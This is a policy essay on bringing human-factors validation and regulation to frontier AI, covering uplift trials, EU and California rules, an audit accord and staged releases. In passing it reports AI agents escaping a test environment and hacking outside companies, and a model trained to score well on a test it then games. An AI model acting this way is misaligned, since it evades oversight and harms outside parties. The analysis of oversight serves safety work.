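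Ibrahim and colleagues also object that standard tests assume a single "universal" user, although people differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models adapt to their users. Testing each group of users separately would be harder for a lab than for a device maker, because almost anyone might use a general-purpose chatbot.

### Trials of how much a model helps someone do harm

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose interaction evaluations for users who want to hurt other people. These would measure "uplift", how much more such a person can do with a model than with ordinary tools alone. A trial needs three conditions: people with web search and other common resources, the model by itself, and people with the model.

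The uplift ratio is *U* = *HAI* / *H*, where *H* is people's average score without the model and *HAI* is their average score with it. Suppose novices score 20 points on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task when they have only web search, and 40 when they also have the model. *U* is then 2. If the model scores 45 by itself, the novices have added nothing to its work and may even have made it worse. Researchers who don't also test the model alone could mistake copying its answers for working with it.

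The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the starting point. An increase from 1 point to 3 gives a higher ratio than an increase from 20 to 40, even though the first group still fails almost completely. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

The labs already run trials of this kind, mostly on biological weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues collected public results, including these:

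| Lab | Task | Participants | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research for creating a biological threat | 100, with 25 in each group | 1.15, not significant |
| Anthropic | Acquiring an infectious virus | 24, with 8 in each group | Not published, not significant |
| Anthropic | Planning how to acquire bioweapons, in the report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not published | 2.1, significant |
| Anthropic | The same task with Claude Opus 4 | Not published | 2.5, significant |
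| Anthropic | Reconstructing a virus with Claude Opus 4.5 | Not published | 1.97 |
| Meta | A cybersecurity challenge | 62 internal volunteers | Not published, not significant |

When a difference between groups is "not significant", chance could plausibly explain it, but the model may still have helped. For a trial with eight people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the difference must be about one and a half times the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary within a group. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough for a 95% chance of detecting any effect that would matter for safety, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also want labs to set a limit in advance and show that the effect falls below it before calling a result reassuring.

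The statistically significant results are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside Opus 4, the uplift ratio was 1.5 and no longer significant. The change could be due to the participants, the scoring or chance, and outsiders cannot tell which without the sample sizes. A good written plan may also be a poor predictor of success in a laboratory.

Still, these trials compare people with and without the model, which the emotional trial did not. So the labs' closest equivalent to a drug trial concerns what users might do to others.

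### People as the models' supervisors

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, give another reason to study people. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, depends on human judgment at every stage. People select training data, compare answers, audit finished models and supervise them at work. The paper identifies five weak points in this supervision:

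- People's judgments are biased and vary with context.
- They disagree about values.
- They have limited attention and can check only so much.
- They find it hard to work out what would have happened otherwise.
- They may lack the expertise to verify an answer.

AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda includes the question of how to design evaluations that reduce human raters' systematic errors before they enter training. The argument for this work applies directly to the large body of research on human feedback, since a better method of learning from raters will also reproduce their mistakes more faithfully. It is less convincing when no rater is involved. If an automatic test scores a model's code and the model finds a loophole in the test, a better understanding of human bias will not close the loophole.

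Users' limited attention is already a practical problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that all relied partly on people for security. Fifteen asked users to approve individual actions. A single programming task can produce dozens of these requests, so users may start approving them without reading them. Wang and colleagues also reviewed 59 papers and counted only five on such approvals.

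### Which results can stop a release

The leading labs publish safety frameworks, which describe dangers serious enough to require stronger safeguards or holding back a model. According to Silva, the frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Trials with human participants have the clearest role here. In April 2026, Anthropic listed two biology uplift trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, also has a section on "human-run evaluations" of biological and chemical risks.

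An evaluation can involve people and still be much less than a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Google asked experts to judge whether an earlier Gemini model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about such weapons. The experts only graded the answers, so the exercise could not show what a novice would have achieved with them.

Even a worrying result usually changes the terms of a release instead of preventing it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it limited the model to vetted users and put safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework and that the company released it with stronger protections.

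The frameworks come closest to human-AI interaction research in their treatment of manipulation, which the labs have handled differently. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, using a variant trained without the usual safeguards. The variant scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models, and went ahead with the release. A trial with informed volunteers would have been slower, but it could have tested whether the model changed anyone's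 mind.

To assess harm to ordinary users, the labs rely heavily on tests of the model's replies. In 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which language models graded. Astra's tests include difficult conversations in which signs of self-harm emerge only gradually, and a separate set for users under 18. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories for teenagers, including emotional reliance. That is good evidence that the replies have improved, but it does not show whether teenagers who use Astra become less dependent on it.

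OpenAI writes that it tests the model without its outer safeguards to make sure the model itself "meets our safety bar", which implies that a bad enough score could have consequences. It is more explicit about the "blocking" alignment evaluations it introduced after its models got out of a test environment. A model must pass these before employees can use it widely as a coding agent, but they test how the model behaves, not how it affects the people working with it.

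When a model does poorly on a sensitive subject, a lab can also fix the problem outside the model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chatbot site. This was quick and probably sensible, but a company that builds a companion chatbot on the same model writes its own system prompt and may leave those instructions out.

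## Whether the same levers could work on frontier AI development

In the United States and the European Union, a company can release a general-purpose AI model without first proving to an outside authority that people can use it safely. Control room designers were in much the same position before 1979. The number of laws, promises and lawsuits involving the labs is growing, but most have little to do with how people use a model.

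### Europe's oversight rule and its code for the labs

The closest counterpart to the American cockpit rule is in the EU's AI Act. Its *Article 14* requires companies to design a "high-risk" AI system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system safely.

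The article covers AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and education, so it doesn't normally apply to a general chatbot. If a software firm uses a lab's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm has to comply, though it may need evidence from the lab to do so.

Article 14 also has yet to take effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives a start date of December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The start date for uses such as hiring was originally August 2026, but an amending law postponed it, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published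 only one standard, on quality management. Unlike the FAA with its cockpit rule, the EU wrote its rule before workable methods were ready, and it is still waiting for them.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, which might ask whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers could have overseers work with the system for a set time and record whether they notice and correct its errors. These tests are slow and need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results for a hiring tool may not apply to a medical one. But a checklist could miss the main danger. The 737 MAX would have passed the stop-button item, because its pilots could cut power to the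 stabilizer's motor.

National authorities will enforce Article 14. For most of the listed uses, the company assesses its own system before selling it, so an authority would usually step in only afterward.

Another part of the act covers the labs themselves. It requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice describes how. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the code's chairs call it a voluntary tool for complying with the act. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies. The code is therefore like the FAA's circular, in that both give guidance on meeting a binding rule.

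ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that the code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, companies write scenarios of how the harm could happen in real life, then evaluate the model and monitor it after release. This procedure would suit research on users well. But the code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. That definition does not obviously cover a model that gradually makes a lonely man dependent on it without anyone intending it.

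The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can impose fines, and it can restrict or withdraw a model, which is the closest power in either jurisdiction to refusing one. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investigations of the two labs could open in December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The investigations would be over the labs' AI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms, so the Commission's first cases will probably not concern ordinary users. Lawyers dispute whether the act covers such hacks, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

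After Three Mile Island, investigators examined a control panel, but the accidents that worry regulators in 2026 draw attention to how labs contain their AI agents. These accidents therefore create little pressure for research on users.

### California's companion chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, deals with users much more directly. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which may include some general assistants. As the legislature passed it in 2025, the law requires companies to have and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, companies must also report each year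 how many crisis referrals they made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

Anyone can check the three-hour reminder, just as anyone can check the three-quarter-inch gap around a warning light in the 1964 military standard. But the law does not require a company to find out whether the reminder leads any teenagers to stop. A company could comply with a message that nearly all teenagers dismiss, and could report thousands of referrals without knowing whether anyone called.

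### What the White House accord asks auditors to check

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a joint commitment with four layers of control. The first is internal controls on the models' capabilities and behavior. An internal team then checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process. The text in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", along with unintended hacking by the models. The word "like" allows harm to users to be included but does not require anyone to consider it.

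The companies have since agreed that each will hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company sets its own standards internally, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

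An auditor under the accord assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, so if the company has no control for emotional dependence, the auditor has nothing to assess on that risk.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a wider scope that includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. For harm to users, this might mean reading the raw results of a trial and asking why the company never ran another. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

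### Buyers, courts and incident reports

Government purchasing, the lever the military used, needs no new law. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, train the people who operate it, and monitor it afterward. These duties fall on the agencies, though an agency could pass them on to suppliers by contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, with the strictest terms for fields such as health and defense.

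The government has less bargaining power over chatbot makers than it had over missile makers, because an AI lab has hundreds of millions of other customers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for a nominal $1. The offers suggest that the labs wanted the government as a customer for reasons other than immediate revenue. That gives the government some influence, but at that price agencies have little money to withhold. Contracts for coding agents look more promising. Large companies and agencies buy these agents for trained staff whose tasks are known in advance, and a bank has its own reasons to want its programmers to be able to stop an agent from deleting its records.

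Liability has become a more active lever than it was in the older industries. The lawsuits over GPT-4o are still undecided, and Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock offering prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply to chatbot harms. A lab that expects to defend its design in court has a reason to keep evidence that it tested the design with users. But it may also have a reason to avoid testing, since a study that found harm could become the plaintiff's strongest evidence. A rule requiring every company to run the study would remove the temptation to avoid it.

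Insurance could replace the unpredictable cost of lawsuits with a regular premium. Insurers might charge a lab less if it had tested its model with users, as some charge less for buildings with sprinklers. But some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and to require any frontier lab that sells to them to carry explicit coverage. Insurers would also need loss records to set a price, and few exist for harm that develops over months of conversation.

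Incident reports could supply such records, but the American rules leave out most of this harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The definition centers on catastrophic risk, stolen models and loss of control, so a user's suicide would not ordinarily count. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes a death that an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to. That could cover a suicide if the company accepts the connection. A hospital can report a faulty infusion pump without the manufacturer's agreement, and a regulator could let doctors, schools and families report harm from chatbots in the same way. It could also let programmers report near misses with coding agents anonymously, as pilots do.

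While the standards are unfinished, the professions can still influence them. Langer and colleagues mention two projects, an international standard on human oversight and a European framework on trustworthy AI, and argue that psychologists and human-computer interaction specialists should help write the tests. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program for AI auditors, with endorsements in particular specialties. Human factors could be one of those specialties, which would give someone on the audit team a reason to ask how the lab had recruited its test users, but neither proposal would oblige a lab to hire anyone.

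### A validation file for a coding agent

Suppose a buyer or regulator asked a lab for a file like the one a pump maker prepares for its human factors validation test. For two of its products, the file might begin like this:

| | Coding agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Professional programmers; people with little programming experience | Adults; teenagers |
| Critical task | Stop a destructive command | Reach human help in a crisis |
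| Likely use error | Approving the command without reading it | Treating the chatbot as a substitute for help |
| Pass criterion | Nobody causes a loss that they cannot undo | The user contacts a person, and no reply discourages it |
| First sample | 15 from each group | 15 from each group, none currently at risk |

The coding agent is the easier case. Each participant spends two hours working with it on a copy of a real project, and the agent asks for approval about 40 times. Without warning anyone, the researchers plant a 35th request that would delete a folder holding the only copy of a customer's data. It comes late because people need time to get used to approving harmless requests.

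Suppose four of the 15 programmers approve the deletion. In interviews, three say they had stopped reading because every earlier request was harmless. The fourth read the command but mistook the folder for a temporary copy. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 8% to 55%. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but it is enough to reject the design, because even 8% is far too high for an irreversible loss.

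The FDA ranks instructions last among remedies, so telling programmers to read more carefully would be the lab's last choice. A better remedy would be to have the agent work where every deletion can be undone. The agent could also show what each deletion would destroy, and carry out harmless commands without asking so that requests for approval are unusual enough to notice. The lab would then repeat the test with new participants.

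The second of these changes brings a new hazard. If software decides which commands are harmless, a programmer never sees the ones it wrongly lets through. The file must therefore also cover that software, including what happens when it is wrong and how the programmer would find out, which Boeing's file on MCAS left out.

### The chatbot, and a harm that strikes one user in 1,000

The crisis task is harder to test because a trial with suicidal people would be unethical, so the lab would have to combine evidence from several sources. Clinicians could judge long simulated conversations. Healthy volunteers could try to get help for an imagined friend, which would show whether they notice the crisis line on the screen and can reach it. After release, the lab could ask consenting users who had received a referral whether they spoke to anyone. This evidence wouldn't prove that a person in despair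 would call, but it would come closer than checking only whether the model displayed a phone number.

Sample size is a worse problem. A test with 15 users has a 1.5% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>15</sup>) of revealing a harm that affects one user in 1,000, by the formula for medical devices. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 users. A manufacturer might accept the smaller test for a pump it sells to a few hundred hospitals. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so a harm at the same rate would affect more than 800,000 people.

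The usual answer is a staged release, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of its users, watches what happens and then widens access. The table shows how many people such a harm would reach at each stage, and how many a harm a hundred times rarer would reach:

| Stage | People | Harmed, at 1 in 1,000 | Harmed, at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation test | 15 | Probably none | Probably none |
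| Paid trial | 3,000 | 3 | Probably none |
| First release | 100,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Second release | 2 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| Everyone | 800 million | 800,000 | 8,000 |

Counting cases doesn't show how many an update caused, because many would have occurred anyway. Suppose an update raises the weekly share of users with possible signs of suicidal planning by a tenth, from OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% to 0.165%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1.1 million users with the update and as many without it, assigned at random. No laboratory study could recruit that many people, but a large chatbot company could in an afternoon. The company would need more users if its software missed some cases and raised false alarms.

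AI labs can compare two designs on a million users and withdraw the worse one overnight, a great advantage over the makers of pumps and airplanes, who could never do this. But the live comparison OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update measured whether people liked the answers. A staged release protects users only if the company has decided in advance which harms to look for and what result would make it stop. Each stage also needs to last long enough, since dependence may take months to develop.

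Staged release also raises an ethical problem, because people in the first stage are test subjects. If a fault harms one user in 1,000, the first release in the table would harm about a hundred people. A lab can reduce this problem by testing with volunteers first, leaving teenagers out of the early stages and telling users that they have a new version. It should also run a validation test before the staged release, because 15 people will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one user in five, and exposing 100,000 users to such a fault would be inexcusable.

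### Where the analogy strains

People use chatbots for nearly everything, whereas an infusion pump has one purpose, so no lab could test every use. But the FDA asks pump makers to test only the critical tasks. AI labs know a good deal about what people ask from studies of millions of conversations, so they could start with the dangerous tasks that are also common. They would still miss some dangerous tasks, and a company that sells its model to other developers knows less about the final products.

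Anyone can open a chatbot without the kind of training that pilots and nurses have. This strengthens the case for human factors, because developers who cannot rely on training have to prevent more mistakes through design. Home blood-sugar meters also go to untrained people, and the FDA expects their makers to test them with such people.

The pace of releases is a more serious difficulty, because a validation test can take months and a lab may change its models every few weeks. In its 2026 guidance on submissions, the FDA offers a partial solution by asking for a new test only when a change affects critical tasks. A lab could likewise run automated tests on every version and bring in human participants when the interface or the model's behavior changes noticeably.

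It is hard to know which changes matter. Retraining can affect any behavior, and each part of the GPT-4o update had looked harmless alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Boeing defended MCAS to regulators by pointing to its success on a military tanker, although the system on the 737 MAX differed in important ways. A lab that argues its new model is much like the last one should have to demonstrate the similarity.

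A model's behavior can also change after release, when the company edits the system prompt or adds memory, or as a conversation grows longer, so a certificate may no longer be valid within months. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when these no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring, and add a new review after a major release or a serious incident. A validation file could work the same way, listing the changes that would reopen it.

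The fifth difference, and the hardest to answer, is that the FAA and the FDA can withhold permission to sell, while no Western authority issues such permission for a frontier model. A June 2026 order in the United States gives the government up to 30 days of access before a developer releases certain models to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed up to 90. Access lets officials examine a model but not refuse it, and the order is about security. Licensing is technically possible, since China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch, mainly to control their content. In the West, the substitutes would have to be buyers who insist on evidence and a European Commission willing to withdraw a model.

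Human factors could remain important even as AI agents do more of the work and people do less. Cockpit automation made the discipline more important for a long time, because the tasks left to pilots were rare, sudden and difficult. Agents can leave people with similar tasks. For example, a programmer who hasn't been watching an agent for an hour may suddenly have to decide whether to let it change a live database.

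When dozens of agents work for days on something their supervisor does not fully understand, no screen design will let her check it all. A trial with real supervisors is still useful then, because it can show that their oversight has stopped working and that protection has to come from somewhere else. Kroll and colleagues warn that AI companies can shift responsibility for safety onto front-line developers and consumers. An approval button has this effect when its users cannot judge what they are approving, because the log still records that a human agreed.

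Many AI safety researchers would object to the whole approach because they think safety work should center on the model, and they have good reasons. Improving a model helps more than improving one product's screen, because every product built on the model benefits. A person cannot be the main safeguard against a system that outthinks them. And when agents hacked other companies in 2026, the cause was not a user misreading a display.

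Kroll and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that safety depends on the whole system of people, organizations and technology, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, as the autopilot did at Nagoya. They consider good model scores necessary but not enough to establish that a product is safe. They go too far when they dismiss concern about future AI as a distraction, given what agents have already done. But they have the better argument about harm to ordinary users, because the same model can be safe with one system prompt and dangerous with another. Human factors can contribute a lot on whether an employee watching an agent would notice it leaving its test environment, though little on how to keep it there.

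### How a mandate could go wrong

The most likely failure is that labs would comply only on paper. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could afterward justify whatever it did as the best possible option. A lab might, for example, hold a workshop with 15 friendly users and file the minutes. An outside review of the test plan before testing, which the FDA encourages, would give some protection.

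But standards that are too concrete, like the 1964 clearances, can be easy to measure without showing whether people can do the task. Trials would also be harder for small firms to afford than for the leading labs, so a badly drawn rule could protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Limiting the rule to the most widely used products would help.

Auditors may depend too much on the companies that pay them. Boeing employees felt pressure when they acted for the FAA, and an outside firm that wants next year's contract can feel it too. People who sell audits have raised this problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of checks on auditors a loophole in the White House accord, and *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both writers would gain from rules that favor established firms, but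 that does not make them wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee the auditors, with power to revoke their accreditation, like the one for auditors of American public companies. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

The last failure is peculiar to machine learning. Unlike a pump, a model can be trained on anything the lab can score, including a test of how it treats users in crisis. The model may then do well on the test's conversations and badly on others. A measure can also mislead when nobody is trying to cheat, as in an older example from Kroll and colleagues. A US healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had cost less for the same conditions because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm underestimated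 their needs, although its developers had been concerned about bias.

Auditors can keep some scenarios secret and replace them often. Measuring what happens to people helps more, such as whether the programmer stopped the deletion or the user reached a doctor, because a model cannot learn to produce those results just by phrasing its answers differently. A persuasive model might still influence what users report, so auditors should measure something other than users' opinions wherever possible.

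### The levers in order

The history of the four older industries supports some of these levers much better than others:

| | Lever | Evidence from the older industries | Position for AI users in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authority that can refuse or withdraw a product | Behind all four lasting mandates | The European Commission has the power, but its attention is on security |
| 2 | A large buyer's contracts | Produced the military standards | Duties fall mostly on the agencies that use AI |
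| 3 | Incident reports | Recall counts helped the FDA win authority over design | US rules leave out most harm to individual users |
| 4 | Liability and insurance | No mandate clearly resulted from them | Many lawsuits, with the main questions undecided |
| 5 | Professional bodies | Supplied people and text, but rarely the mandate | Standards and accreditation still in preparation |
| 6 | Voluntary promises | Companies and utilities often ignored advice they could ignore | The accord's audits, with no required test on users |

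The top two rankings are fairly secure. Contracts rank second mainly because the military was an unusually dominant buyer. They could still be used first, since an agency can require a validation test for coding agents in its next contract without waiting for Congress.

Incident reports rank third, even though they don't force anyone to change a design, because they would make public the evidence that is now mostly in the companies' own logs. Without it, no one can make a case about chatbots like the one the FDA built on recalls. Lawsuits rank fourth, but this placement is the least certain because no maker of cockpits or control rooms faced dozens of suits from its users' families at once. A large verdict could change what labs and their insurers demand.

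The accord would move from the bottom of the table to the top if Congress made its audits compulsory, gave an agency the power to act on the findings and added harm to users to the scope. The table leaves out accidents because nobody can choose to use them, but a public disaster involving a user's mistake would probably do more for human-AI interaction research than any of the arguments for it.
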